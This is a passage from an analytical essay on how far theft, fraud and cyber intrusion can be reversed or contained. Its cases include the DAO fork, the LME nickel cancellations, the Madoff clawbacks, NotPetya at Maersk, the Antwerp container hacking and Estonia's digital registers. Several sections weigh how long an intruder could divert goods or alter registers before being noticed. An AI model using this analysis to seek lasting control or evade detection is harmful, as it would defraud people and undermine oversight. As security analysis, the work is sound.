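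The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that makes the new version incompatible with the old one. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that no single organisation could make this decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, which paid for much of the development. The developers held an online vote in which each ether counted as one vote, and used the result to choose the default setting of the most popular Ethereum software. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* puts support at 87%, though only about a twentieth of all ether was used to vote. The vote was not binding, since every miner could still choose which version to run.

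The fork took place on 20 July, a day before the deadline that Futurism gives. According to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), about 85% of miners followed it. The new rules moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could withdraw one ether for every 100 tokens. This was much more than the theft because it included ether that volunteers had taken out through the same flaw to protect it from other thieves. The fork changed only who held these coins and left the ledger's history alone, although Fortune (2016) called it a full rollback of the malicious transactions.

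Some users objected that a blockchain should never do this and kept following the old rules, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic. The thief kept 3.6 million coins there, worth a few million dollars over the following months. Nobody could force this minority to join the fork, but exchanges and most businesses treated the new chain as the real Ethereum, so most of the value moved with it.

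After the Bybit theft in 2025, several well-known people in the industry asked for a similar rescue, and Ethereum's developers declined. Tim Beiko, who coordinated much of their work, pointed out that the Bybit thieves could move the coins immediately, whereas the coins stolen from The DAO had been stuck in one place. Rolling back the whole ledger would also have undone many unrelated transactions. Someone who had sold ether for dollars that day would have got the ether back and kept the dollars, because a fork cannot reverse a bank payment.

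### The nickel trades of 8 March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is one of the world's main markets for industrial metals. On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia, a large nickel producer, invaded Ukraine, the price of nickel rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to about $48,000. Traders who had bet on a fall were buying to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later found that the largest cause was very large positions in private deals that the LME could not see.

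The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes the following night. The LME's software rejected orders too far from the current price, and a small team in Hong Kong could adjust the limits. The LME had trained the team to look for typing errors and faulty algorithms, so when traders confirmed that their orders were genuine, the team widened the limits. At 4:49 a.m. London time it switched them off. A board member woke at about 5:30 and noticed the prices on a phone. By 6:08 the price was $101,365. Managers met at around 7:30 and suspended trading at 8:15.

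At 12:05 the LME announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight, worth an estimated $12 billion, according to Fountain Court's *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024). Matthew Chamberlain, the chief executive, made the decision under rules that allowed the exchange to cancel any trade where it "considers it appropriate". If the trades had stood, the clearing house would have had to demand about $19.75 billion in deposits from the exchange's members at short notice, and the LME feared that several would fail.

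The cancellation moved the loss from traders who had bet on a fall to those who had sold at the high prices. The hedge fund Elliott had options to buy nickel for between $23,000 and $27,000 a tonne, and said it lost $456 million of profit. The trading firm Jane Street put its loss at about $15 million. Both went to court and lost in November 2023. Elliott appealed, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024). The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, and three other groups of traders then dropped their claims, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*.

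Elliott argued that the LME had taken its property. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that this argument failed because the trades, though they had value as property, were subject from the start to the exchange's power to cancel them. Elliott was not a member of the LME, but it had to accept the exchange's rules to trade through a member.

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, its first penalty against a British exchange. The FCA imposed it for the weak controls that had let the price rise uncontrollably, and it did not affect the cancellation. The LME had by then limited daily price moves to 15%, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), and required weekly reports of private positions.

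Most cancellations follow narrower rules. American stock exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if it contains an obvious mistake, such as a wrong price or number of shares. Someone who wants a trade cancelled normally has 30 minutes to ask. The exchange compares the price with the last one before the error. During the trading day, the gap must usually be at least 10% for shares costing up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones.

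When one event affects more than 20 stocks, exchanges cancel only trades at least 30% away from the reference price, which is why they cancelled Knight Capital's trades in only six stocks. Regulators introduced fixed thresholds after the flash crash, when the exchanges had chosen a 60% threshold after the trades had happened. Newer rules block most trades far from the recent price, so exchanges now have fewer to review. None of these rules lets a trader undo a trade made at a normal price.

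### Recalling a bank transfer

New York's rules on the Buffalo payment are the state's version of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted. Article 4A treats a transfer as a chain of separate orders from one bank to the next. Once the payee's bank accepts the last order, it owes the payee the money, and the payer's debt is discharged. On Fedwire this happens within moments. Finality helps honest businesses because a supplier can ship goods as soon as the money arrives without worrying that the customer will call it back.

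A recall is a request to the receiving bank, which has good reason to hesitate before taking money from its own customer on an outsider's claim. IC3 advises victims to ask their bank for both a recall and a letter of indemnity, which covers the receiving bank's losses if the request turns out to be wrong.

Even an honest mistake between well-known firms can take years to resolve. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and accidentally sent them about $900 million, enough to repay the entire loan. Citibank knew from the first day who had the money. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed it to them anyway. A judge agreed with them in 2021, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2022.

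Freezing is quicker because nobody has to decide who owns the money. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), IC3's recovery team pursued 3,900 cases in 2025, in which thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The share was about 52% for money sent abroad.

Two of the FBI's examples suggest what makes a freeze work. In August 2025, thieves posing as lawyers tricked a group of home buyers into sending them more than $449,000. The real lawyers tried several times to reach the receiving bank, without success. When IC3's team asked, the bank confirmed that the full amount was still there and on hold. Earlier that year, the team had asked another bank to freeze an account that had received a Missouri home buyer's money, and the bank did so. When a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account a few weeks later, that bank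 queried the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

Once money leaves the country, IC3's team forwards the request to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, which asks its counterpart abroad to act. FinCEN can only encourage foreign authorities to stop a payment, and is most likely to succeed if the victim reports the payment within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). Since 2015 the programme has stopped $1.8 billion and returned a little over $1 billion of it to victims.

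People reported $20.9 billion of losses to IC3 in 2025, so the frozen money was about 3% of that. More than half of the losses involved cryptocurrency. The FBI describes thieves who take over a bank account and send 50 or more payments to different banks at once, so the team has dozens of accounts to freeze.

### Clawing back Madoff's payments

A bankruptcy court can undo much older transactions. Bernard Madoff's investment firm in New York reported steady profits for decades while making almost no trades, and it paid withdrawals with other customers' deposits. It collapsed in December 2008, having defrauded customers of about $20 billion.

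American law lets a trustee, the person a court appoints to wind up a bankrupt firm, sue for some of the payments the firm made before it failed, even if the recipients did nothing wrong. Suppose a dentist deposited $1 million with Madoff and withdrew $1.5 million, while a teacher deposited $1 million and withdrew nothing. The dentist's extra $500,000 came from other customers like the teacher, so the trustee can ask for it back. The main time limits are 90 days before the bankruptcy for ordinary payments to creditors and, for fraudulent transfers, two years under federal law and six under New York law.

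The trustee, Irving Picard, had recovered or agreed to recover $15.485 billion by August 2026 (Madoff Trustee, 2026). Almost a third came from one settlement with the estate of Jeffry Picower, an investor who had withdrawn billions more than he put in. Trotanoy, an investment company in Guernsey, returned everything it had withdrawn in the last 90 days, about $29 million. Alpha Prime, a Bermuda fund, returned all $76 million it had received in the last two years.

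The Madoff *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (2026) puts the accepted claims at $20.3 billion, and recoveries come to about 76% of that. The work has taken more than 17 years, cost $2.8 billion and involved 21 foreign jurisdictions. SIPC, an investor-protection body funded by brokers, covered the costs, so they did not reduce what customers got back. The Justice Department separately paid $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims, many of whom had invested with Madoff through other funds.

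### What makes a gain reversible

The cases differ widely in how much of the money somebody managed to freeze or take back:

| Gain | Where it was when people reacted | Share frozen or taken back |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO theft, 2016 | One contract with a built-in delay | Nearly all, on the main chain |
| Nickel trades, 2022 | The exchange's own systems | All |
| Madoff's payments | Known investors and funds | About 76% |
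| Transfers that the FBI's team pursued in 2025 | Bank accounts, mostly American | 58% |
| Binance, 2026 | Stablecoins, ether, bitcoin and others | 45% |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 (Manila part) | Casinos and cash | About 18% |
| Bybit, 2025 | Almost all ether | Under 4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a freeze is only the start of a recovery and the FBI's team selects its cases. Speed matters mostly because it determines where the money is when somebody reacts. After three days, a bank transfer may have become cash, bitcoin or 50 smaller transfers. But speed alone does not explain the pattern. Bybit noticed its theft within hours and recovered almost none of the money, while Picard recovered a much larger share even though some of the payments were years old when he began. He knew who had received the money, and most of the recipients had assets in countries where a court could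 order them to pay.

To undo a transaction, someone must also be able to give an order that others follow. The LME could cancel trades because its members had agreed to its rules, and Tether can freeze its own tokens, but nobody has that power over bitcoin. A foreign state can refuse to enforce an order. For example, no American court can make North Korea hand over a private key.

Even where reversal is possible, it may be too slow and selective to rely on. IC3 received just over a million complaints in 2025, and its team acted on about one in 260. The people who can reverse a transaction tend to act when their own interests are at stake. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so many voters had money in it, whereas the ether stolen from Bybit was about 0.3% of the supply. The LME's own clearing house would have been in trouble if its members had failed.

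This selectivity matters less for lasting power, because anyone who gained enough to matter would probably also harm somebody able to respond. But a response does little good if the gain is already out of reach, as more than $3 billion of the Binance money was.

The slowness of reversal is a more serious weakness. Someone who sells computing time or labour in good faith can generally keep the payment, even if the buyer stole the money. A thief who spends the money within hours may therefore keep the purchases, at least until somebody discovers the theft. Reversal also depends on somebody noticing a problem. The SEC received detailed warnings about Madoff for years, but his scheme ended only when customers tried to withdraw more money than he had left.

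## Shipping software and the 2017 attack on Maersk

Software directs the movement of goods much as it directs payments, but a container moves only when somebody loads, lifts or drives it. In June 2017 malicious software wiped most of the computers at Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company. Maersk took ten days to rebuild them and, working largely by hand, still moved about four fifths of its usual volume. Drug smugglers had come closer to controlling shipments a few years earlier, when they used the computers of companies in the port of Antwerp to find and collect chosen containers for about two years. They still needed lorry drivers to do it.

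### One container from factory to shop

Suppose a chain of shoe shops in Hamburg orders 5,000 pairs of trainers from a factory near Ho Chi Minh City. Each firm keeps its central records, including orders, stock and accounts, in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. The order goes to the factory by electronic data interchange (EDI), which uses standard messages that one firm's software can send and another's can read without anyone retyping them.

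Two more kinds of software run the ports. A port community system lets shipping lines, hauliers, terminals and customs exchange documents on a shared platform. A terminal operating system assigns each container a place in the yard and a crane to lift it, and controls which lorry may take it away.

| Step | Software | What has to happen in person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the shoes | ERP, EDI | Usually a buyer's approval |
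| Booking space on a ship | Shipping line's website or EDI | Nothing, for routine cargo |
| Filling the container | Factory's ERP | Workers pack, seal and weigh it, and a driver takes it to the port |
| Export clearance | Port community system, customs software | Occasionally an inspection |
| Loading | Terminal operating system | A crane and dockworkers |
| Proving who may collect | Bill of lading, on paper or electronic | A courier and bank staff, if it is on paper |
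| Import clearance | Customs software | An officer X-rays or opens some containers |
| Collection | Terminal operating system, release code | A crane and a driver |
| Delivery | ERP | Warehouse staff open the container and count the shoes |

Booking is among the easiest of these steps to reach remotely. Maersk's chief executive, Skou (2019), wrote in *Accelerating our transformation* that by 2018 customers could get a price, book and handle the documents online, and that the company's website took close to 20,000 bookings a day.

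The physical steps often involve no human check. People mostly follow the software's instructions, and a crane driver who lifts the container shown on the screen can't tell whether the instruction is genuine. At some terminals, including one that Maersk owns in Rotterdam, nobody sits in the crane, and driverless vehicles carry the containers across the yard. In this example, the first people likely to notice something wrong are a customs officer, if one checks, and the warehouse staff in Hamburg.

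### What is still on paper

The main paper document is the bill of lading, which the shipping line issues when it takes the cargo. It is both a receipt and a document of title, so whoever holds the original can claim the goods. Firms that use paper originals have to courier them to the importer, who presents them to collect the container, according to the *Bill of Lading standard* of the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), a standards body set up by large shipping lines. Banks often hold the bill in transit as security for a loan. *Shipping industry pushes toward electronic bills of lading as adoption reaches 11%*, from the Company of Master Mariners of Australia, describes how a shipment from Australia to China can wait for weeks while the paper passes through banks in London and Singapore.

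Shipping lines issued just over 1% of bills of lading electronically in 2021 and 11% by August 2025, according to the same article, which uses DCSA's data. Global Trade Review's *Containerised trade industry sets sights on 10% eBL usage* puts the share at nearly 5% between those dates and says DCSA's members carry about three quarters of the world's container trade.

The law is one reason for the slow pace. Britain gave electronic trade documents the same legal effect as paper in 2023, but only a few other countries have done so, according to DCSA's *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust*. Elsewhere the parties must agree by contract to treat the electronic version as valid. Banks also hesitate for reasons other than unfamiliarity. HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute's *Accelerating Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption* (2026) found that banks that barely knew about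 electronic bills were as likely to use them as banks that knew them well.

Paper documents protect shipments less than these percentages suggest. Many shipments travel on a sea waybill, which gives no title to the goods and does not have to be presented to collect them. A shipping line can also release a container on an electronic message after the exporter hands back the original paper bill. Someone who deceived the right office could therefore get a container released without handling a document. As electronic bills spread, someone with the right credentials could also transfer title to the goods remotely.

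Governments have moved faster to digitise the ship's own papers. Since 1 January 2024, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has required governments to run a "maritime single window", one electronic portal through which a ship reports its arrival, crew and cargo. Previously, a ship often had to send similar forms separately to customs, immigration and the harbour master. Some ports may still lack a working portal despite the rule, and the rule does not settle who owns the cargo.

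### Ten days without computers

On 27 June 2017, attackers released malware later known as NotPetya through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many firms used to file taxes in the country. By compromising one small software firm, they gained a way into every company that had installed its program. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 spread in a similar way, but by accident. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying it did not restore victims' files. Ukraine was the apparent target. The CIA attributed the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*.

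Maersk ran M.E.Doc on a server that it was about to move to the cloud. An administrator with wide access had logged in to that server the day before the attack, and NotPetya stole the credential. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, told Computer Weekly that the program infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, by which point "it basically ran out of things to infect". Maersk also lost its internet-based telephones.

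The worst loss was Active Directory, the database that records every user and machine on the network and what each may do. Maersk kept copies in many offices, and NotPetya destroyed all but one, which a power cut had taken offline. Banks says in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that this copy was in Lagos, Nigeria. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief after the attack, says the same in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. Many accounts instead follow a 2018 Wired article, according to which the copy was in Ghana and an employee flew with it to Nigeria to hand it to a colleague. That handover may explain the confusion between the two countries. In both versions, someone carried the data to Europe by plane.

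Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to Supply Chain Dive. These numbers are lower than Banks's, possibly because they exclude machines that Maersk did not reinstall.

By most accounts, the attack disrupted 17 of the 76 terminals in Maersk's network. The Alliance for Securing Democracy puts the number disrupted at 76, which seems to be the total number of terminals. The computers on the ships still worked, but the affected terminals could no longer read the EDI files that listed what was on board. Lorries queued outside closed gates, and staff booked cargo through private email accounts, WhatsApp and spreadsheets.

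Snabe said in iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* that volume fell by only 20% and that "we managed 80 percent of that volume manually". His figure for the drop is consistent with what Skou told investors. According to the security firm LIFARS (2017), Skou said that Maersk's weekly volume fell from about 210,000 containers to between 160,000 and 180,000 in early July, a drop of 14 to 24%. Snabe probably overstated how much of the work was manual, since most terminals kept working and Maersk started taking some online bookings again within days.

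Maersk estimated in an earnings call that the attack cost it $250 million to $300 million (Maersk, 2017). Supply Chain Dive reports that the container line made $220 million after tax in the third quarter, and that Skou said it would have made $450 million to $500 million without the attack. That gap accounts for nearly all of the group's loss from the attack. The terminals' closed gates made the news, but their financial losses were marginal. Much of the damage came from customers who could not book with Maersk and went to other shipping lines.

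The GRU got nothing from Maersk except the damage. NotPetya could erase the list of containers on a ship, but nobody could have used it to redirect the ship.

### Other stoppages, and who caused them

Reuters' list of attacks on American companies in 2026 suggests that attackers have shifted from stealing data to stopping production (Stanciuc, 2026, *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production*). Many of the attackers got in by deceiving a contractor. Two earlier attacks abroad were of the same kind.

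Ransomware disabled the terminal operating system at Nagoya, Japan's largest port by cargo tonnage, on the morning of 4 July 2023. That system ran all five container terminals, so they all stopped. Work resumed in stages on the afternoon of 6 July. Japan's transport ministry estimated that the stoppage affected 37 ships and around 20,000 containers, but there is no official figure for the money lost.

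Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 after detecting an intruder, and its factories began to restart only on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the cost of cyberattacks, estimated the loss at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers. British car production fell by more than a quarter in September, which was enough to shrink the economy slightly that month.

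Stryker, an American maker of artificial joints and hospital equipment, is probably the most instructive case of 2026. Iran-backed hackers attacked the company on 11 March and disrupted it until early April, according to *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* (Newmarker, 2026). The attack on its Microsoft systems interrupted ordering, shipping and manufacturing, Healthcare Dive reports. Sales for the quarter were about $317 million below analysts' forecasts. Britain's National Health Service set up a temporary way to order from the company, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

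Stryker kept its full-year forecast because its managers expected to make up the lost sales in later quarters. Hospitals that postpone hip replacements still need the implants later, so the $317 million was more a delay than a permanent loss. Maersk's loss was more permanent, because a customer who ships goods with a competitor in July does not ship them again in August. The state-backed attackers stopped a large manufacturer for about three weeks, but they do not seem to have gained money or any say in how Stryker operates.

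Two further attacks came in the first week of December. Transnet, South Africa's state-owned port operator, found malware in the Navis terminal operating system on Friday 4 December, according to Malinga (2026), *Supply chain backlogs amid Transnet security incident*. Transnet took the system offline, which halted five container terminals. On Sunday it declared force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a firm from obligations it cannot meet because of events beyond its control. Staff got back into Navis on Monday, according to ABC News' *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026). The separately run Durban Gateway Terminal kept working throughout, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026).

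That Sunday, LG Energy Solution, a South Korean battery maker that supplies Tesla, also detected an attack and shut down its networks worldwide. Seven of its 15 factories were running again the next day (Antoniuk, 2026, *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production*). The company had found no sign that the attackers had taken over its factories.

| Case | What stopped | How long | Loss |
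|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Booking, 17 terminals | About 10 days | $250–300 million |
| Nagoya, 2023 | All five container terminals | About 2½ days | No official figure |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production | About 5 weeks | £1.9 billion, including suppliers |
| Stryker, 2026 | Ordering, manufacturing, shipping | About 3 weeks | Quarterly sales $317 million below forecasts |
| Transnet, 2026 | Five container terminals | About 3 days | Not yet known |
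| LG Energy Solution, 2026 | All 15 factories | 7 restarted within about a day | Not yet known |

In at least three of these cases, the victim switched off its own systems. An intruder can therefore cause a much larger stoppage than they could have ordered directly, simply by being noticed. The shutdown usually also cuts off the intruder's access, so they can no longer give orders through those systems. Ransomware gangs can still make money by threatening a stoppage.

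The cases also differ in how well people could manage without software. Maersk could fall back on spreadsheets because containers are standardized, and a clerk with a list can send each one to the right stack. Transnet also processed some cargo by hand during an attack in July 2021. A car factory needs thousands of different parts to arrive in the right order, and Jaguar Land Rover made almost no cars for five weeks.

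### Antwerp, where hackers found the containers

The Antwerp smugglers wanted the port to run normally. Prosecutors told BBC News, in *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack*, that a gang based in the Netherlands hid cocaine and heroin in containers of timber and bananas from South America. From June 2011, hackers the gang had hired in Belgium broke into the computers of at least two companies at the port, located the containers and got the security details needed to collect them. The gang then sent lorry drivers to pick up the containers before the real owners came.

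The hackers first got in by sending deceptive emails to staff. When the companies noticed and installed firewalls, the hackers entered the building and attached devices to the computers that recorded what people typed, according to ASIS International's *Hackers Turn to Cargo Crime* (2014), citing a statement by the Antwerp prosecutor. The firewalls would have shut out a purely remote intruder, or at least forced them to find a new way in. According to the same statement, the hackers also altered the container data so that the cargo looked harmless.

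The gang also needed people in South America to hide the drugs, drivers in Belgium, and buyers. The gang could be violent when the plan went wrong. In January 2013, gunmen fired on a lorry whose driver had apparently picked up one of its containers without knowing what was inside.

Police suspect the gang of smuggling in 2,200 kilos of cocaine and 1,100 kilos of heroin between November 2011 and July 2013, or about 165 kilos a month, according to VRT NWS's *Brain behind Antwerp cocaine trafficking held in Spain?*. A container that led to several arrests in 2011 held 176 kilos of cocaine, so the gang may have been collecting only about one container a month, in a port that handles several million a year. Workers still noticed that whole containers were disappearing. The shipping companies called the police, who seized about a ton of each drug in 2013, according to SecurityWeek's *Drug Traffickers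 Hacked Shipping Systems to Track Large Drug Shipments*.

The Antwerp case comes closer to control, in the sense used here, than any of the stoppages, because the gang repeatedly got the result it wanted over about two years. Court records that reporters obtained for OCCRP's *Inside Job* describe a Dutch hacker who later used the same method, breaking into systems at Rotterdam and Antwerp and selling cocaine traffickers the data, along with advice on which containers were best for hiding drugs.

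### How long a false destination would last

A thief who misdirects ordinary goods has to deal with someone who is waiting for them. The Antwerp gang mostly avoided this problem because nobody at the port was expecting the cocaine, so nobody complained when it left. The shoe chain in Hamburg would ask about a missing container within days of its due date, and it could track the container long before that.

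The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes a scheme in which American cargo thieves take over a haulage company's accounts and use them to accept real loads. They pass each load to a driver who knows little or nothing of the plan, with papers altered to show a new destination. There, accomplices move the goods to another lorry and sell them. The haulage company may find out only when brokers ask about loads it didn't know it had accepted.

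Cargo theft of all kinds in the United States and Canada cost nearly $725 million in 2025, up 60% on the year before. The average theft was worth $273,990, which implies roughly 2,600 thefts. Thieves can do the software part from anywhere, but each theft yields one lorryload, and they must then start again, often with another stolen identity.

Checking by telephone does not always help. In 2026 Verisk's cargo-theft analysts saw more cases in which criminals had broken into hauliers' internet-based phone systems, which let them answer calls to a number the broker had already verified and sometimes listen in (Verisk 2026). Bybit's signers had the same problem in 2025, because they checked the transfer on a web page that the thieves controlled.

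Small diversions could go on for longer than large ones. If an intruder in Maersk's systems had misdirected one container in 10,000 in 2017, about 21 a week would have gone missing, each with an owner, an insurer and probably a customs file. Any single loss might pass for an ordinary mistake, but over a few months insurers would probably notice that the missing containers had something in common, such as the same release procedure. An intruder who took one a month might go unnoticed for years. Nobuo Miwa, who runs a Tokyo security firm, told Reuters that the attacks which become public are "only a tiny fraction of what's happening" (*Cyberattacks hit global companies from factory floors to IPO*, 2026).

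Redirecting whole ships would fail much faster. The captain would ask the company why the route had changed, the new port would ask who was paying for the berth, and thousands of customers would call. An intruder could perhaps answer some of these questions convincingly for a day or so, especially if they had also compromised the company's phones and email. Keeping that up would be much harder, because so many people would have different information and their own reasons to check.

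People with authority over ships can redirect them for as long as they like. After Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, Maersk and most of its competitors sent their vessels round southern Africa for well over a year, which added about ten days to the voyage from Asia to northern Europe. Customers complained about the delays and extra charges, but crews and ports accepted the new route because the companies had the right to choose it.

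## Digital government in Estonia, India and Ukraine

A state has legal authority over far more things than a company does, and it exercises much of that authority by making entries in registers. An entry can legally make someone an owner, a widow or a pensioner, and officials in many countries now make these entries on computers that an intruder might reach. Estonia has moved more official acts online than almost any other country, and India runs one of the largest systems for paying benefits. In December 2024, hackers shut down Ukraine's registers for weeks.

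Every two years the UN scores countries on their online services, telecoms networks and education. According to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026), South Korea came first in the 2026 survey and Estonia was in the top ten. Of the 194 countries, 151 scored high or very high and ten scored low. About 1.95 billion people live in countries below the average. The score does not measure who decides applications, so a country can do very well even if officials still decide every one.

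### How Estonia's system works

Nearly all of Estonia's 1.3 million people have an identity card with a chip. The chip holds two private keys, one for logging in and one for signing, and each has its own PIN. When someone signs a contract, their computer reduces the document to a short string of digits and the chip signs that string. The key never leaves the card. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from an approved company links that key to the owner's name. The signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

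Estonian digital signatures use mathematics much like that of a bitcoin transfer. Unlike a bitcoin key, though, the certificate behind a signature can be cancelled by the company that issued it.

Estonia keeps its citizens' data in many separate registers, which exchange it through a system called X-Road. If a town wants to check that a child who has applied for a nursery place lives there, its server sends the population register a request with the town's digital seal. The register's server checks that the town is allowed to make this request and sends back the child's address. Both servers keep a signed, time-stamped record, so neither side can easily deny the exchange later.

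Citizens can see on the state portal which institutions have looked up their data, according to a guide from the anti-bribery organisation TRACE. This probably discourages officials from looking up data out of curiosity. It is less useful against an intruder, because a request made with stolen credentials appears under the name of the institution whose credentials were stolen, and someone has to read the list and find the request odd.

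### Which acts still need a person

People in Estonia can apply for nearly every government service online, but several services cannot be completed that way. Estonia nonetheless describes itself as completely digital, and according to Global Estonian's *Estonia is now 100% digital*, people have been able to complete every government service online since December 2024, when divorce became the last to move. A former government technology chief told the German broadcaster DW that a spouse can reach the button for submitting a divorce application in 45 seconds. Both spouses must then meet an official, who formally ends the marriage.

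| Official act | Group | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a death | Automatic | The doctor's electronic statement goes straight into the population register |
| Recording some other family events | Automatic if databases confirm the details | Otherwise an official checks the application |
| Founding a company | Filed online, official decides | A court registrar checks the application |
| Selling a home | Filed online, official decides | A notary certifies the sale, by video if the notary agrees, and a court department updates the land register |
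| Court judgment | Filed online, official decides | A judge decides, sometimes after a video hearing |
| Divorce by agreement | Person present | The couple apply online, then meet an official or notary |
| Marriage | Person present | Both partners appear together |
| Arrest | Person present | Police detain the person, and a judge must approve more than 48 hours |

The automatic group is small but growing. An amendment to Estonia's *Vital Statistics Registration Act* (Riigi Teataja, 2009), in force since December 2025, lets the population register's software make an entry "without direct intervention by a vital statistics official" if databases confirm the details of an online application.

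A death entry also records the end of the dead person's marriage and any change in the custody of their children. Someone with a credential stolen from a doctor could therefore, in principle, register a living person as dead and their spouse as widowed. Under the act, entries count as correct until somebody proves otherwise, so the living person would have to prove the mistake, which should be easy if they can go to an office in person.

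In Estonia, a marriage takes place before it is entered in the register. Under the *Family Law Act* (Riigi Teataja, 2009), the couple must be in front of an official at the same time. The official asks whether each wants to marry the other, declares them married if both say yes, and then registers the marriage. The official must also immediately print and sign a paper copy. A marriage is void if the person who certified it had no right to, or if either partner never agreed. An intruder who added a marriage to the register would therefore have recorded a marriage that never took place.

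Property is much easier to reach. The Estonian Chamber of Notaries' *Remote Authentication* says that notaries can do everything by video except certify marriages and divorces. The law firm NJORD reports that notaries did 6% of their work this way in 2020 and 8% in early 2021, during the pandemic. A foreigner can therefore buy a flat in Tallinn without going there, but has to convince a notary, who can refuse to handle the sale by video.

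Estonian judges have also kept their role. The justice ministry denied a 2019 Wired report that the country was developing a "robot judge" for small claims.

### The identity-card flaw of 2017

On 30 August 2017, researchers told RIA, Estonia's information system authority, about a flaw in the chips of its identity cards. The chips generated keys from too narrow a range of numbers, so someone with enough computing power could work out a private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that this would cost no more than about $40,000 a key. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, which, according to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), made it theoretically possible to impersonate a cardholder and sign documents.

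The flaw affected about 800,000 cards, held by more than half the population. Estonia still held local elections in October, with online voting. On the night of 3 November, after the researchers had published their method, the authorities suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. The cards were still valid as identity documents, but their owners could no longer log in or sign with them.

RIA and several companies had written software that replaced a card's keys with a different kind. Owners could run it at home with a card reader, and about 330,000 cards had new keys a month later, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the Estonian bank LHV, told customers that police service centres would update the cards of people who could not do it themselves. From April 2018 the authorities cancelled certificates that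 had not been updated.

ERR News' *Potential security risk* (2017) reported that the flaw did not affect cards from before October 2014, which had a different chip, or Mobile-ID, which keeps the keys on a phone's SIM card. Existing signatures stayed valid because each had a time stamp that could prove the owner had signed before anyone knew of the flaw, according to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*.

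An intruder who had worked out thousands of keys would have lost the use of them all that night. Switching off credentials is a strong defence against lasting control, but Estonia could do it only because it knew about the flaw and people had other ways to identify themselves. It would be much harder in a country with a single kind of credential.

### Fingerprints and grain in India

India's Aadhaar system links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. The government has issued more than 1.4 billion numbers, some of them to people who have since died. It uses Aadhaar to pay pensions, scholarships and farm subsidies directly into bank accounts. It reports making close to ₹7 trillion (about $80 billion) of these "direct benefit transfers" a year, including grain and fertiliser as well as money.

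Government benefit payments start from an official list, unlike UPI payments, which people make to one another. Someone who altered the list could redirect a lot of money, at least until pensioners who had not been paid complained. State and village officials decide most of what goes on the list. For example, a farming family gets ₹6,000 a year from one central scheme only if state officials confirm that it owns land and is eligible.

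Distributing subsidised grain depends even more on people nearby. A family member goes to a ration shop and puts a finger on a fingerprint reader, which sends the print to the Aadhaar database for checking. If it matches, the dealer weighs out the family's rice or wheat. The check was supposed to stop dealers from claiming grain for invented or absent customers and selling it elsewhere.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested this in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The state agreed to introduce the fingerprint check in random order across 132 blocks (subdivisions of a district). It did so in 87 of them in 2016, and the other 45 served as a comparison. The researchers asked thousands of households how much grain they had received and counted the difference between that and the amount the state had sent out as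 leakage.

The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage. Families who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less grain than before. Dealers apparently stole mostly by giving real customers too little grain, which checking a customer's identity does not detect.

In mid-2017 the state started using the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have, and sent that much less. Leakage fell sharply. But some dealers had already sold the grain they were supposed to have, and the researchers estimate that between a fifth and a third of the reduction came out of what households received. The state dropped the deductions within months.

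Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the reforms reduced corruption but did substantial harm, since 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call the researchers' summary misleading. They argue that the deductions were so brief that they hardly change a story of "pain without gain". The two sides disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves. I would put more weight on the first phase because it was the randomised part.

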